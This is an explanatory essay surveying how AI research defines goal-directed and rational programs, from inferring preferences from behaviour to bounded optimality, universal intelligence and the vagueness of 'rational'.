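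In the third account she is perfectly rational, and her goal is again the copied utility function, applied one action at a time. In the fourth she always does the reverse of what she wants. The fifth is the most troubling. It puts a minus sign in front of both parts of the sensible account. The signs cancel, so it predicts the same behaviour, but an AI that believed it would try to make her ill.

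Choosing the simplest account does little to favor the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that could write out the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second, third and fourth accounts need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the simplest possible. The fifth adds only the reversal to the sensible account, so it is almost exactly as simple.

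They also argued, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complex than the near-simplest ones because it has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of that effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't show which part of the price someone would pay is bias and which is preference.

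The result depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could make the sensible account the simplest by inventing a language that encodes it as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that in any reasonable language, operations such as reversing a sign are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward function can run as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the second, third and fourth accounts, but one could mix those accounts to divide the complexity more evenly.

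Economists who infer preferences from choices often assume that people choose rationally, which is close to the third account. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. These assumptions vary somewhat. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

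### Is a goal the better explanation?

One way to exclude copied goals is to ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a plain description does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that makes this comparison. They define a "device" as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and they describe an "agent" by the goal it optimises. A falling stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is borderline because both descriptions are short.

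The calculation starts with even odds. Let G be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D its probability averaged over all the devices. Then

probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

If the goals together give the behaviour a probability of 0.02 and the devices give it 0.005, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8.

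Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. They allowed only four goals, one for reaching each balloon, but about 100 trillion deterministic rules for reacting to the square ahead and the previous move. None of the four goals is "make exactly these moves", so the copied utility function can't arise. A more general version of the method allows every possible goal but halves a goal's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A copied goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy it copies, so it is no better than a device description.

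Their agents also have some probability of choosing an action other than the best one for their goal, so a system can count as an agent without being perfectly rational, a distinction Kenton and colleagues' test couldn't make. But the model treats these mistakes as random, and people's mistakes often aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that methods that assume random error go wrong when someone repeats the same kind of mistake. If the doctor smokes every evening, such a method may well count smoking as one of her goals.

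The observer's choices also affect the result. In the grid, Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals. In the general version, the observer must choose a programming language and decide whether computing time matters. If it doesn't, a device can contain a whole agent, since a program that works out the best action for a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. The evidence for an agent over a device then has an upper limit, however long the observer watches. If computing time does matter, Orseau and colleagues warned that everything may start to look like an agent, and suggested lowering the initial probability of complex goals to compensate. That adjustment is guided by a judgement about which answers look right, not by the calculation.

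They accepted this, saying that whether something is an agent is "observer-relative". Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the definition rests on Dennett's view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. They also criticise the experiments for using only small grids.

### How well does the goal predict?

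*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, gives a score instead of a probability. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The prediction allows for any level of skill. It assumes that the system chooses each action with a probability that depends on the action's expected utility:

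probability of an action = e^(β × its expected utility) / the sum of the same expression over all available actions

The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the predicted choice is random. As β grows, the model increasingly favours the best action, and when β is negative it favours the worst. For a single decision, the score is

goal-directedness = the maximum over β of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of available actions)]

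where ln is the natural logarithm. For several decisions, one adds up the terms before averaging.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side, with equal probability for each. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction therefore gives going towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is then

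0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that ignores the cheese and moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, although they mention that one could give the mouse a negative score instead. That change makes little difference if the observer doesn't know the mouse's goal and considers every possible one, since the mouse can then be credited with wanting to avoid the cheese. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a creature that gets what it wants from one that does the reverse, and Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't separate these two either.

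MacDermott and colleagues exclude copied goals by letting the observer define utility over things other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse has the cheese. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which things the observer picks. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the observer includes the policy's own actions and allows a wide enough range of utility functions. They therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own output text would not be very insightful.

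The vending machine's score depends heavily on this choice. Suppose half the people who press the button have paid. If the observer considers only whether a customer ends up with a chocolate bar, the working machine scores 0, because it gives out bars half the time and a preference for or against bars doesn't help predict when. If the observer also considers whether the customer has paid, the machine scores 0.69, because the goal of giving bars to exactly those who have paid predicts every choice. Leaving out the machine's actions doesn't exclude a copied goal here, since whether the customer has a bar shows exactly what the machine did. The jammed machine also scores 0.69, with the goal of letting nobody have a bar.

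The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may also differ from the goal it was built to pursue. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for reaching any of four goal squares. The policy scored 18.9 for that goal. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy's behaviour, and the average score rose to 35.4. The policy was optimal for the wider goal, but it always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better.

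### Looking inside the program

An observer who can read a program's code has more evidence than its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for either, given what she believes.

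If Alice were a program, her code could show which goal she has. Suppose one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. That version is clearly trying to win money. Another version, which estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, is clearly trying to lose to him.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If a programmer had swapped the labels for the chances of winning and losing, code that seemed aimed at winning money would actually be aimed at losing. The learned quantities in a neural network don't come with names. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering a network might one day reveal what it is directed towards, but they described that research as still in its infancy. Even observers who can read the code have to decide what its internal quantities stand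 for before they can identify the program's goal.

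## How has AI research defined a rational program?

AI researchers have never agreed on one definition of a rational program. Under most definitions, a program is rational if it does what can be expected to turn out best by some measure. The definitions differ in how much time the program has to think and how many situations it must handle.

In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field and found no unified account of a rational agent, although the concept is central to AI. Depending on the author, a rational decision may be the one closest to what a human would decide, the one with the best outcome, or a good one that the program reaches as fast as possible.

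Russell and Norvig's AI textbook sorts the field's aims by whether a program should match people or an ideal standard, and whether it should do so in its reasoning or in its behaviour. A chess program that copied a grandmaster's blunders would match a person's behaviour but not the ideal. A program could behave ideally without reasoning if its designer happened to build in the right rule.

AI researchers usually judge behaviour, which is easier to observe than reasoning. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's comparison of disciplines, AI researchers consider an action irrational if it fails to maximise expected utility. Economists also consider inconsistent preferences irrational, while philosophers look for beliefs and actions that are unjustified or inconsistent.

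### The textbook definition

For Russell and Norvig, a rational agent acts so as to achieve the best outcome or, when it is uncertain, the best expected outcome. Which action that is depends on four inputs:

1. the performance measure, which scores how well things go,
2. the agent's prior knowledge of its surroundings,
3. the actions available to it, and
4. its percepts so far, meaning everything it has taken in.

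A payroll program that pays a dead employee can be rational by this definition. If its records list her as living and it has no evidence otherwise, paying her is the best action given its information. If it has received a notice of her death and pays her anyway, it is irrational, because it had the information to do better. Neither verdict requires the program to have beliefs, which Davidson thought essential. Almost no program is therefore non-rational, since any program that takes in information and acts on it can be judged rational or irrational.

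The performance measure can reverse the verdict. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), use the example of a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. Suppose the machine reads a smudged postcode and gives a probability of 0.9 that the letter belongs in bin 14. It can send the letter there or reject it, which leaves it for a person to sort and scores 0. If a correctly sorted letter scores 1 and a wrongly sorted one scores −1, the expected score for sending it is

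0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

so the machine should send it. If a wrongly sorted letter scores −20, perhaps because the letters contain medical results, the expected score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

and the machine should reject it. A program that always sends such letters is rational by the first measure and irrational by the second.

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It describes the problem the designer has to solve, and the program need not represent it. Because the goal is fixed in advance but may not be the program's own, an ordinary bug, such as sorting the numbers 9, 10 and 2 as text, can make a program irrational in this sense.

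The same issue arises with language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word or piece of a word, while users judge whether its answers are correct and its reasoning coherent. A model may predict well and still seem irrational to its users, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call the "GenAI Evaluation Paradox". "Paradox" is a strong word for this, since the program is again being judged by two different measures. They add that training a model to be safe generally conflicts with accurate prediction, so even developers use more than one measure.

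*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects to equating rationality with maximising utility. It argues that utility becomes a moral standard once people use it to judge whether someone acted correctly, so nobody could then act rationally but unethically. It proposes calling agents that merely maximise utility "ethical" and keeping "rational" for a broader notion connected with reasons. The argument that utility becomes a moral standard is doubtful, because not every standard of correctness is moral. A chess program that loses its queen for nothing has played incorrectly but not unethically. The paper's stronger objection is that people ordinarily use "rational" to mean more than having consistent preferences and pursuing a goal efficiently.

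### Allowing for the time it takes to think

A program needs time to work out which action is best, and the situation may change before it finishes. Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality that treat this problem differently.

**Perfect rationality** requires an agent to maximise its expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. It must therefore choose without delay, and Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists except in trivial environments. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue that Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply there are problems no machine can solve. Time is the more practical obstacle. A mail-sorting program may never meet an unsolvable problem, but letters keep arriving while it decides where to send each one.

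**Calculative rationality** requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. Researchers have built systems that meet this standard. But a calculatively rational chess program might take 10^50 times too long to find the right move and would lose on time.

**Metalevel rationality** requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. A chess program with a time limit, for example, would have to examine whichever positions lead it to the best move in that time. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. Choosing what to think about also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem. Rough versions are still useful, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks.

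**Bounded optimality** requires the agent to run the best program that its machine can run for its task. It applies to whole programs, so it doesn't require a separate calculation of how long to think about each decision. Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that the best program takes into account that the machine can do only a certain amount of computation before the world changes. The formula is

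l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

where

- M is the machine,
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run,
- l is one of those programs,
- **E** is the set of environments that the agent might face, each with a probability,
- V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running l on M, averaged over those environments, and
- "argmax" picks out the program for which V is highest, which is l_opt.

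The formula for perfect rationality differs only in taking the maximum over all possible policies, including those that no program could carry out in time. Restricting the choice to L_M ensures that at least one program can meet the standard. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess, even though nobody knows which.

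### When a rough program beats an exact one

An essay on Edge illustrates bounded optimality with a pedestrian in the path of an oncoming car. Deciding to pull him away is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

Russell and Subramanian give a numerical example with three rules that a program can use to choose an action. A rule's quality is the expected reward from following its recommendation.

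| Rule | Running time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the program is given its deadline, it should use the best rule that finishes in time. With a deadline of six seconds, the medium rule scores 0.5 and the slow one scores nothing, because it finishes a second late. With a deadline of three seconds, only the quick rule finishes in time.

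Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, and that the program gets a signal when it arrives. The slow rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so a program that uses it alone has an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium rule finishes in time with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A program can also run the rules one after another and follow the best recommendation it has when the signal comes. If it runs all three in order, it has the quick rule's answer from the second to the seventh second and the medium rule's answer after that. It never finishes the slow rule. Its expected reward is

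0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

which equals that of the medium rule alone. No other order does better, so both programs are bounded-optimal. A program that uses only the slow rule is not, although its answers are the best when it manages to give one.

Whether a program is bounded-optimal also depends on the hardware. Suppose the deadline is six seconds and the owner buys a computer that runs twice as fast. The slow rule now takes 3.5 seconds instead of seven, so a program that uses only the medium rule is no longer bounded-optimal, although its code hasn't changed. Calling the program irrational in this sense means that its designer could now write a better one.

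Bounded optimality is easy to confuse with bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" when he urged economists to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with an account suited to agents with limited knowledge and computing power. Simon's agents often "satisfice", meaning they stop at the first option that is good enough. A mail sorter would satisfice if it accepted the first reading of a postcode to which it assigned a probability of at least 80%. It would be bounded-optimal only if no other threshold or method would do better on the same machine.

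Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi replace metalevel rationality with bounded rationality in their list of the four notions. They say bounded optimality is arguably the best framework but is often difficult to achieve. Because of this difficulty, Russell and Subramanian define a weaker version, asymptotic bounded optimality, and it is easier to prove that a program meets this standard. Their definition extends the way computer scientists already define an optimal algorithm.

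Under each of Russell and Subramanian's four notions, a program is either rational or not, because each notion requires the best of something. Programs can also be scored by their value V, which shows how far they fall short of the best. In the example with the random deadline, the program that uses only the slow rule gets 84% of the best program's score.

The notions also allow a simple reflex program to be fully rational. Such a program responds to its current input by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, without remembering or planning anything. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Russell and Norvig rank reflex agents lowest, followed by goal-based agents, utility-based agents and, at the top, agents that learn. But they rank designs by general capability, and a simple design may be the best for a particular task.

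| Notion | What counts as irrational? | When is a reflex program fully rational? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Any action that is worse in expectation than another, including waiting too long while thinking | When its rule always gives the best action in time |
| Calculative rationality | Choosing wrongly even with unlimited time | When its rule always gives the best action, however late |
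| Metalevel rationality | Thinking about the wrong things, or for too long or too short a time | When no further thinking would improve the result |
| Bounded optimality | Running one program when the same machine could run a better one | When no other program would do better on that machine |

### A score across all environments

Bounded optimality depends on which environments the designer includes and how likely she thinks they are. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this choice by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Some psychologists distinguish intelligence sharply from rationality, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that Russell offered his notions of rationality as possible definitions of intelligence.

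In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward replaces an explicit statement of the goal, which an agent without language couldn't understand, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. The measure is

Υ(π) = the sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score,
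- π is its policy,
- μ is an environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate,
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts four times as much as one that takes 12.

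In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every round, which is right half the time. A reflex program can follow this strategy perfectly. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, exactly one head comes up in only 18% of rounds and two heads in 81%. A program that counts heads and changes its guess would do far better.

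Suppose the game with fair coins takes 10 bits to describe, the game with biased coins takes 12, and V is the proportion of rounds won. In units of 1/4096, the reflex program gets 4 × 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.18 from the two games. The program that learns gets slightly less than 4 × 0.5 + 0.81 = 2.81, because it loses a few extra rounds before it detects the bias. A reflex program can therefore be perfect in one environment and still do poorly overall.

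The measure ranks programs as more or less successful, but it has no pass mark that separates rational programs from irrational ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise expected reward under these same weights. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can get arbitrarily close to its score. A program could achieve an excellent score without doing any reasoning of its own, by storing AIXI's responses to every possible history for a long enough initial period and looking them up.

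### Why should simple environments count for more?

Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A common intelligence test question is what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, followed by 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

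Legg and Hutter also described a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets a note only for answering "yes". After twelve rounds, the intelligent answer is clearly "yes", but the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regarded "yes" as the more intelligent answer. Their measure gives the same result on average, because a game with a special rule for the thirteenth round generally takes longer to describe and so has less weight.

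*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the number sequence shows only that people regard simple answers as intelligent, not that simple environments are more likely or more important. The measure is also hard to turn into a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can approach the exact score only in the limit.

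### The ranking depends on the reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fixed the language by choosing a "reference machine", a theoretical computer that can run any program. Hutter later helped show how much this choice matters.

The choice of machine matters little in some uses of complexity. A program written for one machine can run on another through a translator, so changing machines changes every program length by at most a fixed amount. If a system only predicts a sequence, a poor choice of machine causes a limited number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter proved that there is no similar guarantee for an agent that acts. An agent may avoid an action because it initially assumes the action would be disastrous, and so never find out that the assumption was wrong.

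Leike and Hutter showed that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine ranks that policy as close to the top as one likes. On the machine they constructed, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but never rewards it again once it does anything else. This environment has so much weight that any other policy is too risky. They call the resulting assumptions "dogmatic" because the threat of this punishment would keep even AIXI to an arbitrary policy.

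A different reference machine can put AIXI itself near the bottom. The version of AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine begins with some particular action, and we can construct an environment in which that action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the different machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

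Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. This makes it hard to exclude their machines by replying that nobody would choose anything so peculiar, as Armstrong and Mindermann do about invented languages. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by considering how easily each can simulate the others, but his method didn't produce an answer.

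Another proposal is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some standard machine. This doesn't settle which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude the dogmatic machines either. With the margin in Leike and Hutter's construction set at 0.001, the translator in one direction needs only about ten bits. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on how complicated the favoured policy is, and "do nothing" is one of the simplest possible policies.

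Pareto optimality is a standard that uses no weights. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy does. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives full reward forever after the policy's choice at the first point where the two differ, and no reward after the rival's. This resembles the copied utility function, except that the environment, rather than the goal, is chosen to suit the policy.

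Leike and Hutter found one standard that does not depend on the reference machine and that some policies fail. It requires the average gap between an agent's expected reward and the best it could still achieve to shrink to zero over time. An agent can meet this standard by entering a trap, because once it is stuck there, even the best available action earns very little. Meeting the standard also takes a great deal of exploration. The one agent they cite that meets it has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

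## Does rationality come in degrees, and is the word vague?

Rationality comes in degrees, because one belief or choice can be more rational than another. The word "rational" is also vague, because it has borderline cases. Philosophers disagree about whether something slightly less than fully rational still counts as rational, and neither fact settles the question. Statisticians and economists can measure how far beliefs and choices fall short of coherence, but two measures sometimes rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

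### Gradable, vague, many-sided and ambiguous

A word is gradable if it allows "more" and "less", and vague if it has borderline cases and no sharp cut-off. "Tall" is both, so the two features are easy to confuse. But "acute", when it describes an angle, is gradable without being vague, since a 20-degree angle is more acute than a 70-degree one and the cut-off is exactly 90 degrees. "Lake" is vague because some bodies of water are borderline between lakes and ponds, but it isn't gradable, since nobody says Lake Superior is "more lake" than Lake Geneva.

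A word is many-sided if it depends on several things that need not go together. "Healthy" is many-sided, because a person can have a strong heart and bad knees. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bank" does. Castroviejo, McNally and Sassoon, in *Gradability, Vagueness, and Scale Structure*, treat vagueness, measurement and dimensionality as separate issues in the study of gradable properties.

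"Rational" has all four features. It is gradable, so it makes sense to ask which of two programs is more rational. It is vague, so there may be no definite answer to whether either program is rational. It is many-sided, so one program may have better beliefs while the other makes better choices, and perhaps neither is more rational overall. It is also ambiguous, so two people who seem to disagree about the programs may be answering different questions.

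Rationality can be judged by more than one standard, and a sharper cut-off wouldn't settle which one to use. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, divide theories of rationality into those that emphasise consistency with a set of principles and those that ask how well someone achieves particular goals. They illustrate the difficulty with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and, if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about her own payoff should accept any offer above zero, and in some experiments chimpanzees behave this way. People sometimes take fairness into account instead. The chimpanzees are more rational if only the payoff counts, but a person who also values fairness may be acting rationally when she turns down a small offer.

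### A chess engine that looks less and less far ahead

Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. We can construct a similar series for rationality.

Imagine thirty-one chess engines that differ only in how many moves ahead they search. One searches thirty moves ahead, the next twenty-nine, and so on down to an engine that searches none and plays the first legal move on its list. Then someone argues as follows:

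1. The engine that searches thirty moves ahead plays rationally.
2. If an engine plays rationally, so does the engine that searches one move less.
3. Therefore, the engine that searches no moves ahead plays rationally.

The conclusion is absurd, since the last engine will leave its queen to be captured whenever the list begins with the wrong move. But it follows from the premises after thirty steps, and the second premise is hard to reject. Rejecting it seems to require that rational play begin at a particular depth, say nine moves, even though searching nine moves deep is little different from searching eight.

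Supervaluation, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, rejects the second premise without naming such a depth. A supervaluationist considers every acceptable way of drawing the line rather than looking for one correct line. An acceptable line must classify the clear cases correctly, and it can't count an engine as rational while excluding one that searches further. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

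Suppose the acceptable lines set the minimum depth for rational play anywhere from four moves to twelve.

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The twenty-move engine plays rationally. | True | No acceptable line asks for more than twelve moves. |
| The two-move engine plays rationally. | False | Every acceptable line asks for at least four. |
| The eight-move engine plays rationally. | Neither | It passes if the minimum is four to eight and fails if it is nine to twelve. |
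| The eight-move engine either plays rationally or doesn't. | True | Every line puts it on one side or the other. |
| If an engine plays rationally, so does the one that searches one move less. | False | Every line has one engine just above it and another just below. |

The paradoxical argument therefore has a false premise. On this theory, it is true that rational play begins at some depth, but not true of any particular depth that it begins there. Critics find this hard to accept. The word "acceptable" is also vague. If four moves is an acceptable minimum, three might be too, and one could build a new sorites series from the cut-offs themselves.

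Many comparisons don't depend on where we draw the line. The twenty-move engine plays more rationally than the two-move engine in any case. But *Comparative Vagueness* (accepted by *Mind* in March 2026) argues that sorites series arise for comparatives too, and not just because people can't perceive or exactly measure small differences. On its account, neighbouring items in such a series are not relevantly distinguishable, but the small differences between them can add up to a relevant one. So in a series of engines running from two moves to twenty, each may be as rational as the next for every relevant purpose, even though the last is clearly more rational than the first.

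One can also replace "rationality" with a more precise term, such as "bounded optimality", which has no borderline cases once the machine, the task and the scoring are specified.

### Is "rational" like "tall" or like "closed"?

Another way to block the argument about the chess engines is to deny that even the thirty-move engine always plays rationally. Peter Unger argued that a surface is flat only if it has no bumps at all, and Roy Sorensen argued similarly in 1991 that nothing is rational unless it is perfectly rational. On his view, the thirty-move engine's choice isn't rational if it misses the best move because that move depends on something thirty-five moves later. Siscoe (2021), in *Does Being Rational Require Being Ideally Rational?*, argues that Sorensen was right about one sense of "rational" and wrong about another.

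The argument relies on a distinction from linguistics. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* classifies gradable words by whether their scale is open or closed, and by whether the standard for applying them is absolute or relative to a context. "Tall" has an open scale, since anything could be taller, and a relative standard, since a tall child may be shorter than a short basketball player. "Closed", said of a door, has a scale with a top, since a completely shut door can't be any more closed, and an absolute standard, since strictly speaking a door slightly ajar isn't closed.

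In *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism*, Siscoe treats calling a door closed when it is open an inch as loose talk that the context can rule out. On a plane about to take off, a crew member can say that the door needs to be closed but is still open an inch. A zoologist hoping for a record can't similarly say that a snake needs to be long but is only thirty-one feet, because "long" has no maximum degree that she could insist on.

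Siscoe's main test is whether people can use an adjective to pick out one of two things. If one pipe is somewhat longer than another, people can point to "the long one". If one door is nearly shut and another is wide open, they can't point to "the closed one", because neither is closed. To test "rational", Siscoe surveyed twenty native English speakers online. They read about two students who had got Cs on all their previous calculus tests and had studied as much as each other for the latest one. John was very confident he had got an A, and Tyler was very confident he had got an A+, the best grade in the class. John's confidence was less unreasonable, but most participants said neither student had a rational degree of confidence, and only 25% thought the word could distinguish between them.

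A second survey, of twenty-one people, gave a different result. Participants read that Sherlock Holmes was a master detective and that Doctor Watson was less sharp, often mistaken and slower to reach conclusions. Most pointed to Holmes as "the rational one". Siscoe attributes this to an ambiguity in "rational". In its sanctioning sense, which is absolute, the word applies to attitudes that accord with reason. In its capacity sense, which may be relative, it applies to those who have the faculty of reasoning. If Watson is appropriately confident that the chauffeur committed a crime, it sounds odd to say that Watson's confidence and Holmes are both rational, just as it sounds odd to say that a man's complexion and his business dealings are both fair.

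A chess engine can be a rational player compared with other engines even if its last move wasn't rational. Someone who calls an AI irrational may mean that it lacks a capacity or only that one of its outputs was wrong.

The surveys are weak evidence that the sanctioning sense is absolute. They were small, and they differed in more than whether they asked about a person or a degree of confidence. Both students were plainly overconfident, while Watson was merely worse than Holmes. Siscoe also notes that nobody can pick out "the long one" from a road of 9,000 miles and another of 18,000, because both are so obviously long. Similarly, the two students might both be so obviously overconfident that neither could be "the rational one", even if "rational" worked like "long".

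Siscoe was arguing against philosophers who think that a belief can be rational without being the most rational one available. One of them, Han Li, describes a case that Holmes solves and Watson doesn't, although they have the same evidence. Watson's belief is worse than Holmes's, but it seems wrong to call it irrational merely because he isn't a genius. In the 2021 paper, Siscoe holds that "rational" always means the top of a scale, so rationality requires the most rational attitude available, but that this attitude can differ between an ideal thinker and an ordinary person.

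In *High Standards*, Väyrynen (2026) proposes that "rational" sets a demanding standard below the maximum. Watson's belief could then be rational and Holmes's more so. The proposal also allows for scales with no maximum, as when an engine could always play better by thinking longer. But it brings back borderline cases unless we can say exactly how high the standard is. Siscoe's account avoids them by setting the standard at the maximum, but this makes the slightest lapse irrational. On that account, we learn very little from finding that an AI has some irrational beliefs until we know how irrational they are.

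### The least rationality a believer can have

A system has to reason to some extent before it can be irrational, so there is also a question of how little reasoning is enough. Cherniak approached it by asking how we predict what people will do. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches his opponent run to the hiding place. The trick works because she wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and acts on that belief.

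Cherniak considered three possible requirements for having beliefs and desires.

- **No rationality.** One theory says that people believe exactly the statements they would affirm. This allows someone to affirm that there is a fire and that fire destroys photographs, and then do nothing about it. If beliefs needn't affect actions, Holmes couldn't have predicted anything from them.
- **Ideal rationality.** A believer would do everything that, according to her beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. Then an opponent who was occasionally forgetful or careless would have no beliefs at all.
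- **Minimal rationality.** A believer would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given what she believes and wants.

Only the minimal requirement fits the fact that we often predict one another's behaviour successfully. Nobody could satisfy the ideal requirement, because everyone has limited time and memory, which Cherniak called the "finitary predicament". Even a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy and could think until the heat death of the universe would have these limits.

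He applied the same idea to inference. Suppose we say that someone living below a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If she never draws useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break, these beliefs can't lead her to flee, and Cherniak would deny that she has them. Drawing sound but useless conclusions isn't enough. Someone who could infer only "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining", and then longer repetitions, would not have beliefs.

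Given enough time, a creature that moved at random would do some of the things appropriate to almost any set of beliefs. Cherniak therefore added that a believer must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. Neither "some" nor "too many" is an exact number, so the lower boundary is vague. Systems above it have beliefs and can be irrational, but a system below it is non-rational, however badly its behaviour turns out.

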